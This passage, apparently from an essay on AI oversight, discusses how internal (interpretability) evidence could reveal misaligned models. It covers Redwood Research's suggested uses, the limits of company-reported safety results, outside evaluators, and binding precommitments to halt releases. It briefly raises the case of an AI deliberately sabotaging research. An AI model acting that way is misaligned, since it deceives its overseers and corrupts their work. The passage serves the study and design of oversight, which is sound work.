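Redwood Research still sees several uses for internal evidence. Researchers could use it to find an input that makes the model do something plainly harmful, then show people the behaviour. They would have to be careful about how hard they searched, because with enough effort they might make any model look misaligned. Internal evidence could also support one interpretation of an ambiguous act, for example when it is unclear whether an AI sabotaged research on purpose. Staff who found the evidence convincing could take extra precautions with the model, even if the company as a whole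 did nothing.

A reassuring result is also hard to believe because the company reporting it wants to release the model. Amodei admits in the September essay that although Anthropic's system cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that they can assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They could check whether the company left out inconvenient findings, but they would be using the same tools, which would miss the same things.

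Companies could also commit in advance to act on certain readings. Redwood Research imagines a legally binding contract that would in effect be a bet between people who are more and less worried about misalignment. If a company had already agreed which readings would stop a release, nobody would have to convince it to trust the tool after an alarm. Before signing, the company would need to know how often the tool gives false alarms, and it would have to measure that rate again for each new model.
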